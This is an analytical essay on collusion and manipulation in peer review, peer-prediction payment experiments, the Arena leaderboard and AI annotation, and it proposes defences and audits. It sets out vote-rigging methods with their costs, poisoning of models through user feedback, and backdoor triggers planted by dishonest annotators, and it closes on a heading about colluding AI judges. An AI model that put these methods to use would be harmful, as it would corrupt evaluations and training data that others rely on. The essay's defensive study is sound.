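Zhou and colleagues measured those two steps separately. Coordinated bids raised the share of target papers with a colluding reviewer from 28–30% to 72–77%. Colluders scored these papers about two points out of ten higher than honest reviewers did, which raised the average score by nearly 0.9. Because the conference was small, bids strongly influenced who reviewed which paper, so colluders probably got more of their target papers than they would at a large conference.

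Organisers who looked only at the overall quality of accepted papers would miss the harm to other authors. When 5% of Xing and Brian's reviewers used all three methods of evasion, 70 honest papers lost their places among the 1,500 accepted. Two-person deals with cover bids displaced 51. Yet the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the displaced papers and those that replaced them were nearly equal in quality.

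Real conferences are also very inconsistent near the cut-off. Littman recalls a 2014 experiment in which two committees at the same conference judged the same submissions, and one rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. Collusion therefore adds a small bias to an already noisy process, which makes its effects hard to find in real data. The noise doesn't excuse collusion, because bad luck can affect anyone, while a ring's gains always go to its members.

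These gains and losses come from simulations. Xing and Brian matched the number of papers and reviewers, the workload, the scores and the acceptance rate to published conference figures. No public data established the value of an inflated review (b), the penalty (π), the discount factor (δ), the share of respondents who are genuine or the chance that organisers notice a recruitment post. The losses from making a bid and from being reported are also assumptions. These unknowns mainly affect the results about when deals can last. The figure of 70 displaced papers depends on other assumptions, mainly that 5% of reviewers collude, though nobody knows the real share, and that a favour adds about two points to a score.

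### Raters with nothing to trade

In Xing and Brian's simulation, only reviewers who had submitted a paper could collude, because the others had nothing to offer in exchange. Most people who compare chatbot answers have nothing to offer either. For them b is zero, and as b approaches zero the threshold rises above 1, so no discount factor can reach it. Rings that trade good ratings are therefore unlikely in ordinary annotation.

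The reassuring part of the model also doesn't apply to annotators who are paid for matching answers. If they agree to choose the first answer shown, none of them can profit by breaking the agreement, so they don't need trust, repeated interaction or a group that remembers who cheated. Strangers can therefore make this kind of deal more easily than they can agree to swap reviews.

Bribery is somewhere in between. Outsiders approached ICLR's reviewers, which shows that a rater can have something to sell without having submitted anything. A single sale has the same weakness as a single swap, because a rater who is paid first gains nothing by delivering the rating, and a buyer who gets the rating first gains nothing by paying.

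The model is a much better fit for annotators who review each other's work, because a good review may help them keep their jobs. They may also work together for months, so δ could be higher than among conference reviewers. But they can trade favours regularly only if they often get each other's work. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a bid raised the chance of getting a particular paper from 0.3% to 31%. A company can remove most of that advantage by assigning reviews at random across a large pool, but letting workers pick their own tasks restores it.

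Assigning work by expertise instead of by choice doesn't completely remove the risk of collusion. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2025) shows that even when reviewers don't bid on papers, colluders can manipulate the automatic comparison between a reviewer's past work and a new paper. Annotators could similarly manipulate their assignments by misstating their expertise.

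A company that assigns all the work itself also has no bids to search, so it would have to look for rings in the scores, as in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), which defines the problem using authorship records and the scores reviewers gave. That approach needs raters who also have their own work in the pool. Otherwise there are no returned favours to find, and the company has to look for suspicious agreement about other people's work.

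## Do people report honestly when payment depends on their peers?

Most peer prediction schemes have dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one, and the mathematics doesn't show which one people will settle on. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser expected the honest one, because raters often can't talk to each other and many people would rather not lie. Experiments have had conflicting results.

### The candy game

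*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled experiment on how people choose among these equilibria. The researchers recruited 3,533 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 1,988 played the main games and the rest took part in a pilot or dropped out.

Players imagined themselves as children collecting candy on Halloween. The children visit one of two types of house, with equal chance. M&M's make up 20% of the candies at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one candy. A clown then asks what it was and pays each child according to everyone's claims. The instructions avoided words like "lying" and stressed that the clown couldn't check.

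The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each person earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. The first version compared each player with one other, chosen at random:

| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
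| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the other players are honest, a player who got M&M's can expect 92 cents for reporting honestly and 67 cents for lying. A player who got a gummy bear can expect 90 cents for honesty and 57 cents for lying. Players average 91 cents when everyone is honest, but they each earn $1.20 if everyone always claims gummy bears and $1.50 if everyone always claims M&M's.

The other four versions changed the payments:

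- The second paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents otherwise, so neither candy was the obvious one to agree on.
- The third compared each of four players with all the others, and paid so that unanimous claims were not an equilibrium. A group could still settle on three players always claiming one candy and the fourth always claiming the other.
- The fourth also used four players, and paid only 15 cents each for unanimous claims, compared with an average of 50 cents for honesty.
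- In the fifth, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round.

The researchers could see each player's candy and claim, but not the player's strategy. They inferred it with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player follows one of a few strategies and occasionally switches, and used the model to find each player's most likely sequence of strategies. A simpler method that checked only for consistent claims gave almost the same results about which strategies groups settled on.

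| Version | Honest players | Other players | Where groups ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&M's pay most | About 15% throughout | A third always claimed M&M's, and another third switched to doing so | About 46% all claimed M&M's, 5% were honest |
| 2. Any match pays the same | 32% at the start | Those who gave up honesty nearly all switched to gummy bears | 36% all claimed gummy bears, under 4% were honest |
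| 3. Unanimity is unstable | 20% throughout | More than half claimed almost at random | None were honest, under 5% split three to one |
| 4. Unanimity pays badly | 16% throughout | 26% always claimed M&M's by the end | None were honest, under 2% all claimed M&M's |
| 5. Flat pay | Two thirds throughout | The rest used other strategies | Not applicable |

Theory had left open whether people could find an uninformative equilibrium without talking. In the first two versions, they did so just by watching one another's claims. In the second version, two lies were equally good, and some players explained afterwards that they had coordinated on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of candies.

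### Why discouraging agreement didn't produce honesty

The third and fourth versions look worse for the payment view. They paid most for near-agreement, an idea from Jurca and Faltings, and players mostly stopped making unanimous claims, but no group became honest.

However, the fourth version gave players very little financial reason to be honest. Based on its payment table, a player with three honest colleagues would have lost only about one cent of a 50-cent bonus by always claiming M&M's. In the first version, the same lie would have cost 18 cents. In the third, honest reporting paid about 8 cents more than answering by coin toss.

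Honesty wasn't the most profitable behaviour in the fourth version either. Players averaged 57 cents. If all four had ignored their candy and claimed M&M's at random 70% of the time, they would have averaged about 60 cents, because every round would have looked like an honest round at the better-paying house. This isn't an equilibrium, since each player could earn even more by always claiming M&M's, but players who experiment can still discover that something pays better than honesty. The result is therefore good evidence against those particular payments, and weaker evidence against a scheme with a large reward for honesty.

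The comparison with flat pay is also flawed, because people on flat pay played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. The experiment does show that most people report honestly when they gain nothing by lying, but not how much of the dishonesty in the other versions came from the payments and how much from watching other players lie.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, make two further objections. First, flat pay usually gives people no reason to work, but that didn't matter here because reporting a candy takes almost no effort. Second, nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a real organiser would want to point them towards it.

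Kong and colleagues propose making honesty "focal", meaning that raters earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. Many payment formulas make honesty an equilibrium, and they first choose one under which it pays more than any other equilibrium where reports still carry some information. They then adjust the payments, using all the other raters' reports, so that honesty also pays more than the equilibria where reports carry no information. Unlike Jurca and Faltings's analysis, theirs covers raters who randomise their reports.

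The proof applies to questions with two answers, and the organiser must know how raters' opinions relate. One answer must also be more common than the other. If both were equally common, a group that swapped every answer would produce the same pattern of reports as an honest group, and no payment based on the reports could distinguish the two groups. The candy game's answers are split 45% to 55%, so it meets the requirement for unequal frequencies.

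People don't always settle on the best-paid equilibrium. In the fourth candy game, honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity, but players still didn't settle on it. They would probably need to see the advantage easily, which is hard when payments depend on a table of other people's possible answers.

### Simply telling people that honesty pays

An organiser can avoid that difficulty by telling raters only that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how the payments work. Prelec recommended this for the Bayesian Truth Serum.

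Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the Serum in a 2012 survey that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Gao and colleagues report that psychologists in the Serum group admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check the answers. The result is evidence of honesty because people have an obvious reason to hide misconduct and little reason to invent it.

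Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes and objects that most tests of the Serum tested only the announcement. He calls using the announcement alone the intimidation method, and finds that it works quite well. Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would give away. Those who knew the gift was real gave 44%, those who knew it was hypothetical said 77%, and those who faced a hypothetical choice plus the announcement said 47%. In a study by Aaron Shaw and colleagues, the announcement made ordinary people's ratings of online content more accurate.

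These results don't depend on the payment formula, so an organiser could get them without it. Some evidence suggests the formula matters as well. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants got no announcement but saw their scores after each question, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. But when other researchers added running scores to the announcement in a test with coin flips and dice, the scores made little further difference.

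The announcement is also true only if other raters are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold. One-off survey participants are unlikely to find out if it is false, but annotators who work on a project for months can compare their pay and may stop believing it.

Fully explaining a payment scheme also has risks. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a scheme that pays people for accurate forecasts of events rather than for agreement with peers. Giving participants clear information about the incentives led to error rates above 40%, even though they knew the correct probability.

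### Entrepreneurs in Amravati

The most encouraging field evidence comes from *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020), a study of 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. The researchers put neighbours into groups of about five and asked them to rank one another on income, profits, assets and other measures. They gave half of the groups a reason to lie by telling them that high rankings would improve a person's chance of winning a $100 grant.

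That reduced the correlation between the rankings and people's true circumstances by 24% to 35%. Participants favoured themselves, their families and their close friends. The researchers also paid some groups using a version of the Bayesian Truth Serum designed for small groups, and told them that honest people would earn, on average, an extra two thirds or so of a day's wage.

Payment roughly doubled the accuracy of participants' reports about others, whether or not a grant was at stake. Without payment or stakes, someone whose neighbours ranked them ten percentiles higher was actually only about 1.4 percentiles higher. Payment added another 1.4 to 1.7 percentiles. The estimate for groups with a grant at stake is imprecise, because its standard error is half as large as the effect. Payment also made people less likely to favour family and friends, but it didn't make their reports about themselves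 more accurate.

An earlier experiment with Indian farmers, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), gave a similar result. Unpaid farmers lied to help family and friends win cash prizes, and payment improved their reports. Paying farmers based on how their reports compared with their peers' worked about as well as paying them after checking the facts.

The Amravati result looks solid. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the study's main findings and found one minor coding error, in an analysis that didn't concern payment. It is less clear what caused the improvement. Hussam and colleagues didn't explain the payment formula to participants, so telling them that honesty pays could account for part of it. According to their *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2021), people in the paid groups also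 predicted how others would rank each neighbour, by dividing 20 orange coins among the possible rankings. The unpaid groups didn't make these predictions, and making them may have led people to think harder.

Participants also sat behind privacy screens, partly to prevent coordination. The study therefore shows that payment can outweigh one person's wish to do a friend a favour. It didn't test whether payment can stop a group from agreeing on its answers, as players did in the candy game.

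### When a good answer takes work

Supporters of peer prediction mainly want it for tasks where raters would otherwise be lazy. Lehmann describes a better test of this by Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could draw marbles from the chosen box to improve their guess, but each draw required an extra task that earned nothing by itself. The researchers fully explained the payments and gave no hint that honesty was best.

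People who earned money by betting on their peers' answers did more of the extra tasks than people on flat pay, and people who bet on the correct answer did the most. Those who did more work also guessed better. This is direct evidence that paying people based on their peers' answers can increase effort.

Other results point the same way, with smaller effects or weaker tests:

- Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, developed a scheme to reward effort. According to Lehmann, it slightly improved peer grading in a real class, and a later study found a similar gain in online workers' reports about themselves.
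- In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people made forecasts. Those who earned more by predicting an expert team's forecasts were more accurate than people on flat pay, and almost as accurate as people paid by the true outcome. But the experts earned their own pay from true outcomes, so they were closer to a trusted judge than to peers.
- A scheme very similar to Baillon, Peker and van der Zee's had no effect on honesty in a separate study.

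Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too thin to recommend these schemes for practical use.

### An actual attack, and noisy pay

The Replication Markets project asked people to forecast whether published research findings would replicate. It scored their surveys by peer prediction, using an algorithm that in theory took a lot of coordination to defeat. In the eighth round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that made up about a third of the surveys. The attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, but by the organisers' account its effect on both would have been smaller than they had feared. This is mildly reassuring about the forecasts but less so about the payments, since the attackers stood to gain something from a scheme meant to make such attacks unprofitable.

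Even without an attack, honest raters may see little connection between their work and their pay. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) used simulations and four semesters of real peer grades to test whether payments track the quality of students' grading. A student might grade only three to six submissions per assignment, so luck greatly affects the payment. They point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't the same as a B, even if a scheme is fair on average.

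Most existing schemes tracked quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the ones that tracked it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reports. Adding a statistical model of how graders differ improved some schemes in both respects. Burrell and Schoenebeck didn't observe anyone responding to the payments, but their result suggests one reason why people might not learn to be honest. A careful annotator who earns less than a careless colleague this week has little reason to think that being careful leads to higher pay.

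### An experiment that would settle more of the dispute

A decisive test would give raters a task that takes effort and let them talk privately. Private talk is normal in this kind of work. Mechanical Turk workers use several forums, and Gao and colleagues had to monitor these forums to keep players from discussing the candy game.

Researchers could ask annotators to compare chatbot answers, some of which contain factual errors that take a few minutes to find. They would know where the errors were, but wouldn't use that knowledge to set pay for the peer prediction groups. They would randomly assign whole groups of annotators to flat pay, peer prediction or spot checks, with the same average pay, and give half the groups in each condition a private chat. Assigning individuals wouldn't work, because people in the same chat affect each other.

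The details would have to avoid the weaknesses of the earlier studies:

- Honesty should be worth a substantial part of the pay, not one cent.
- Annotators should get new partners regularly, as Gao and colleagues suggest for future work, so that the result doesn't depend on small fixed groups.
- All groups should make the same predictions and get the same amount of information about other people's answers.
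- Some groups should hear only that honesty pays, while others get a full explanation of the payments.
- The longer answer should be the worse one about half the time, so that researchers can tell when a group has agreed to choose by length.

If the payment view is right, annotators paid through peer prediction should find more errors than those on flat pay, even when they can talk to each other. Its critics expect communication to eliminate or reverse that advantage. If they are right, a company whose annotators share a Slack channel would do better to spend the money on spot checks.

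## How exposed are public votes and paid annotation of AI outputs?

Arena's voters earn nothing by agreeing with one another, so the experiments on payment hardly apply to them. Their votes are instead exposed because anyone can vote and some people have a financial stake in the result.

### What a small ring can do

On Arena, formerly called LMArena, visitors type their own prompts, vote between two models' answers, and learn the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings, and visitors may vote as often as they like. A model joins the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

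Suppose a new model has won 1,000 of its 2,000 battles against equally strong opponents, and a small ring adds 100 false wins. The ratio of wins to losses rises from 1 to 1.1, so on the Elo scale the model gains

400 × log10(1.1) ≈ 17 points

That is more than twice the seven-point lead the top model held in late November 2026. A model with 10,000 wins in 20,000 battles would gain only 1.7 points from the same 100 votes. Even that gain could matter lower in the ranking, where scores are closer together.

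To cast those votes, the ring has to recognize its own model's outputs. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because models have habits of wording and formatting that a simple statistical classifier can learn. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, picked out a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy in tests on 22 models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. Both teams used models that are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but a developer promoting its own model knows that model far better than an outsider does.

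The ring also has to wait for its model to appear in a battle. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models on the site at about 300. If Arena chose them equally often, each model would appear in one battle out of 150, and 100 votes for it would take about 15,000 battles. New models may appear sooner, since an April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentions showing new and leading models more often.

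### Why votes on other models count too

Min and colleagues noticed that the ring doesn't need to wait for its target model to appear in a matchup. Arena fits all the Bradley–Terry scores together, so a vote between any two models can change the position of a third.

Suppose model A is three points behind model B, which has won 1,000 of its 2,000 battles. The ring votes against B in 20 more battles, none of which involve A. B's ratio of wins to losses falls from 1 to 0.98, which lowers its rating by about 3.4 points and puts A ahead. The ring can also help A less directly by voting for a model C that A has often beaten. This raises C's rating, so A's past wins over C count for more.

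Min and colleagues simulated both approaches with about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes and an attacker who always knew the models' names, voting only in the target's battles raised the target by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. Voting in every battle still raised the target by five or six places when it appeared in none of the new battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the attacker's gain by about one place on average.

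A more realistic test, with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, gave smaller gains of three to five places. The paper's abstract mentions improvements from only hundreds of votes, but its main tests use thousands. Many of the tested models also started low in the rankings, where models usually have fewer votes and are easier to move.

### The price of a place

Huang and colleagues estimated what it would take to move models at the top. In their simulation, which used a similar set of real votes, the attacker votes only when the target appears and skips all other battles:

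| Move | Votes for the target | Battles, including skipped ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The common summary that a thousand votes can change the leaderboard comes from the second column. The third column better measures the work required, and it is the one to compare with Min and colleagues' 20,000 votes, because they count every battle.

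The cost of an attack has three parts:

total cost = (accounts × price of an account) + (battles × cost of a battle) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, an attacker could cast every vote from one account, and Huang and colleagues estimate the total cost at about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Defences can force the attacker to use more accounts or spend more on each battle. If Arena allowed each account 100 battles, moving a model from second place to first would take 450 accounts. If it also rejected reused prompts, and the attacker had to train a new classifier for each prompt, a battle would cost about $2.20 and the same move about $99,000. That estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier still helped their target models on prompts it hadn't been trained on.

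Looking for unusual voting patterns also helps, but only to a limited extent. Honest voters have broadly similar preferences, so someone who always backs one model and votes at random in other battles stands out. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an attacker who followed the public ranking in those other battles did not stand out. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies the errors, but this would give readers a less accurate leaderboard.

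Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes that contradict the expected result too strongly. Their vote-rigging methods still raised a model's rank by more than six places under the strictest version. The filter would also discard honest votes from people who saw a weak model give an unusually good answer.

### Who would pay it

Nobody has published a price for a place on the leaderboard, although Fleisig and colleagues note that rankings influence publicity, funding and which models people use. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and that the company claims tens of millions of visitors a month. A developer that expects a top rank to bring in customers could easily justify spending $99,000.

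Bettors are more constrained. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by a company that sells bot detection, points out that a manipulator only needs to improve the odds enough to cover the cost. If an attack raised the chance of winning a bet from 20% to 70%, spending $99,000 on it would make sense only for a payout above $198,000. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* shows that 531 people traded $447,000 in one market settled by Arena's ranking at the end of 2025. Few of them can have stood to win more than $198,000. If the attack cost $440, though, a payout above $880 would be enough.

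A bettor who manipulates a ranking only needs it to be wrong when the bet is settled. One current market will pay out based on Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Castle describes a similar bet on music. In June 2026, a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart, and a betting market paid out. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. There is no public proof that a bettor bought the streams.

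### Honest votes, misleading scores

Using about 100,000 votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found two ways to raise a model's rank that don't require anyone to misreport a preference.

The first is to choose the prompts. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask everything in Hungarian and vote honestly. In the simulation, this moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Other models gained up to 15 places with at most 10,000 extra votes, and as few as 500 moved some of them. An expert who checked these votes would agree with them, but the mix of questions is wrong, since few of Arena's readers want to know which model is best in Hungarian.

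The second is to enter extra models. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against ten rivals, and B wins 62%. Someone then adds ten copies of a model that A beats 90% of the time and B only 70%. A's average rises to 75% and B's to 66%, so A moves ahead although neither has changed. Bradley–Terry scores behave much like these averages. Adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised most targets by one to seven places, and one from 19th to 4th. This would be harder on Arena itself, which lists only original models that are available to the public, but a developer can legitimately release a family of similar models.

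Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by type and giving each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian prompts count no more than a few. To reduce the gain from extra models, they also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

How well these findings apply to Arena's main leaderboard depends on its size, because the researchers expect the number of votes needed to raise a model's rank to grow roughly in proportion to the total. In their data, gaining two or three places took under 2% of all votes. On a text leaderboard with five million votes, that would be up to 100,000 votes. Arena's newer and smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much closer to the size they tested.

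### What has happened on Arena

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a way to detect malicious users. It was adding CAPTCHAs and logins when the paper came out in January 2025. Arena said in a note in the paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

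There is still no publicly confirmed case of coordinated false votes changing Arena's rankings. One anonymous forum user claimed to have made thousands of dollars by betting on the rankings and voting with a script. Arena answered that its safeguards filter out such votes. Neither account has been publicly confirmed. For ethical reasons, all the studies above ran on copies of old data, so they don't measure how many false votes Arena's defences would catch.

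The documented problems concern developers' entries, not voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If each measured score has a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will look about 20 points better than it is. Arena replied that this bias disappears quickly. Under its current rules, it marks such a score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. Arena also complained that Meta should have made it clearer that one Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

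Outsiders can't rule out vote rigging, and they may now have less data for detecting it. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced, promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The current rules promise only "a fraction" of the data. They cover how Arena lists and samples models but not how it protects the votes.

### Annotators who share accounts or answers

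Even less is public about paid annotation. There seem to be no published figures on how often people who rate AI outputs share accounts or compare answers. The closest measured case is the attack on Replication Markets, whose participants forecast research results.

Account sharing can take two forms. A skilled person may pass the entry test and then let someone else do the work, which lowers quality without coordination between raters. One person may also run several accounts, which is more dangerous because their matching ratings look like independent agreement. On an item with three raters, anyone who controls two of the accounts decides the majority.

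Random assignment makes it difficult for one person to hold most of the places on an item. If workers can't pick their own tasks, someone who owns 5% of the accounts in a large pool will hold at least two of the three places on only about 0.7% of items. The company can also check identities, and unlike Arena, it already has bank account or other payment details for every worker.

Answer sharing takes less organisation, since many workers already use the same forum or Slack channel. Most messages there are probably ordinary questions about confusing instructions. But in the same conversations, workers can also reveal which items are tests or settle on a rule of thumb that everyone then follows, and it may be hard to say when helping a colleague becomes collusion.

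### When workers ask the same chatbot

Workers who ask a chatbot for their answers can give matching answers without communicating with each other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study which estimated that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a text summarising task. Nobody knows the share among today's expert annotators. Choosing between two answers takes less writing than a summary, so copying saves less effort, but it is also much harder to detect when the worker's only output is a click.

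The effect on the trained model can be large. Suppose people are evenly divided between long and short answers, and a popular chatbot always picks the long one. If 34% of workers copy the chatbot, as in the earlier example, 67% of the labels will favour the long answer. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a gap of about 0.7 between the two scores because of the chatbot's preference, whereas honest labels would produce no gap.

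### Scoring the agreement a chatbot can't explain

Peer prediction rewards copiers for agreeing with one another. Zhang and colleagues try to repair it by asking whether workers agree more than the chatbot's opinion would lead us to expect. For a question with two answers, the method works like this:

1. The organiser gets a chatbot's labels for the same items, or for some of them.
2. It sorts the items into those that the chatbot called good and those that it called bad.
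3. It applies Correlated Agreement within each group, so that workers score only by agreeing more often on shared items than on different ones.

In the earlier example, half of all items are good, and workers and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Of the items the chatbot called good, 80% are good. Two honest workers agree on a shared item in this group 68% of the time, and their answers to different items in the group match about 56.5% of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115. Workers who copy the chatbot say "good" to everything in the group, so they score 0 with any partner. If items weren't sorted by the chatbot's answer, an honest pair would score 0.18 and a pair of copiers 0.50.

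The method depends on the organiser having the same chatbot as the copiers. Suppose the copiers all use a different one, which disagrees with the organiser's on a random 10% of items. Within each group, two copiers would always agree on shared items, and their answers to different items would match 82% of the time, so they would score 0.18 together, more than an honest pair. But copiers would average more than honest workers only if they made up more than roughly 39% of the pool. At 34%, a copier would average about 0.06 and an honest worker about 0.08.

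Zhang and colleagues' method similarly requires that, after allowing for the organiser's chatbot, honest workers have more in common with each other than copiers have with honest workers or with other copiers. They tested this condition on two datasets of subjective labels with five widely used language models, and it held consistently when the organiser and the copiers used the same model. They also added simulated cheats to the data. Their score was the most robust of the methods they compared at finding these cheats in mixed crowds.

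That covers workers who do some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. It doesn't cover more elaborate strategies, such as answering "yes" if either the worker's own judgment or the chatbot's is "yes". Ruling those out requires a much stronger condition, that copiers' answers have almost nothing in common after the organiser adjusts for its own chatbot's answers. In the data, repeated answers from the same model usually still had something in common after that adjustment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching arbitrary cheating may take a substantial number of trusted answers.

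The method also assumes that items are interchangeable and that human judgement is what the organiser wants. The second assumption is reasonable for preferences, but not for factual questions that chatbots answer better than the workers do. The score can't detect human shortcuts that the chatbot doesn't share, such as always choosing the more confident answer.

I think this is the most promising fix to peer prediction for annotation, but the test used simulated cheaters. Real workers would learn which chatbot gets them caught and switch to another.

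### Feedback from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and a developer can train on those ratings. Users choose their own prompts, so a group that wants to influence the model can concentrate on one subject. Suppose a chatbot collects a million ratings a month, of which 200 concern a certain company's products. If 300 more people coordinate and each add one rating on those products, they supply 60% of the ratings on that subject but only 0.03% of the total. A filter that looks for unusual activity across the whole service could easily miss them.

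Dishonest ratings have changed models in experiments. In 2025, Almog Hilel, Idan Shenfeld, Jacob Andreas and Leshem Choshen showed that even one user may be enough. The user got a model to include a false claim in some of its answers and upvoted those answers. After training on the ratings, the model was more likely to repeat the claim to people who hadn't asked for it. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had earlier shown that dishonest annotators could plant a hidden trigger phrase that made a model comply with harmful requests, but this required corrupting a much larger share of the training data, roughly 5%.

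Both were laboratory studies in which the researchers did the training themselves. They show that this route exists, but not that anyone has used it on a commercial chatbot. Developers presumably filter and sample user ratings before training on them, and may use them only to spot problems. They rarely publish the details, so it is hard to say how many coordinated ratings would end up in the training data.

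### Protections that fit each setting

Payment rules are no use for public votes, since paying Arena's voters would mostly attract more bots. Arena's main protection is that it chooses which models a visitor sees, which is already a form of the second view. But voters choose the prompts and can skip battles they don't care about, which weakens this protection. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Arena could also calculate a second score using only voters it had invited at random, as X now does for Community Notes. A large difference between the two scores would be a good reason to delay a ranking.

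Checks against trusted answers would help Arena less. It could include battles in which one answer is plainly broken, but these would catch only careless bots, not voters who lie only about close battles. Arena's remaining option is to change how it aggregates votes, by limiting each account's influence and giving each type of prompt equal weight. Taking the median vote on each battle wouldn't help, because each battle has only one voter.

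An annotation company can use all four views, but it should probably start with the third, because it knows who its workers are, can withhold work from those who fail, and can have an expert review an item after the answers are in. Random assignment is cheap and removes most of the danger from multiple accounts. Zhang and colleagues' score is better suited to choosing which workers an expert should check than to setting pay, because an honest worker with unusual taste will also score badly. Robust aggregation can do little when an item has three raters, although Kleine Buening and colleagues' median could limit the influence of a single annotator who rates many items.

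User feedback is the hardest to protect from manipulation, because developers can't pay for honesty or check most opinions, and users decide what to rate. The best option is probably to ask a random sample of users about a random sample of answers, and to treat unsolicited ratings as reports of possible faults. An expert should check any factual claim before developers train the model on ratings that reward it. These precautions would leave a lot of free data unused, so a developer who considers manipulation unlikely may decide against them.

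### What operators would have to publish

The studies of Arena measure what an attacker could do, and only the operators have the data to show what attackers actually do. Arena could make vote rigging much easier to study by releasing, for every battle:

- a stable code for the account, with no personal details;
- the two models, the type of prompt and the approximate time;
- the vote, or the fact that the visitor skipped the battle;
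- whether Arena discarded the vote, and for what reason.

Arena's FAQ says the current public data contains prompts, outcomes and model pairs. Without account codes and records of skipped battles, outsiders can't see that one person voted for the same model 300 times after looking at 20,000 other battles. Arena could report each model's score with and without the discarded votes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which already lists new models and changes in method. Researchers could then check whether votes shift in the hours before a betting market settles and shift back afterwards.

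Publishing account codes could help someone identify a voter from their prompts, and publishing detailed reasons for discarding votes would show attackers what to avoid. Releasing the data a few months late, without the text of the prompts, would reduce both risks.

Annotation companies would need to record which workers judged each item, the order of the answers, the time spent, the results of any checks and how a few common chatbots would have answered. They should also record signs that several accounts belong to one person. Their clients are unlikely to let them publish all this, but an outside auditor could examine it and report a few summary figures, such as the share of items on which linked accounts held a majority.

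Even with complete logs, an operator would miss attackers who behave like ordinary voters. To estimate how many false votes get through, the operator can hire people to cast some, keep a list of those votes and check how many its filters catch. If the filters catch 800 of 1,000 planted votes, and also discard 4,000 other votes that turn out to be false, then about 1,000 more false votes have probably got through. This estimate assumes that real attackers are no better at hiding than the hired ones, so the true number could be higher. The operator would have to remove the planted votes before calculating any scores.

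## Can AI judges collude without an agreement?

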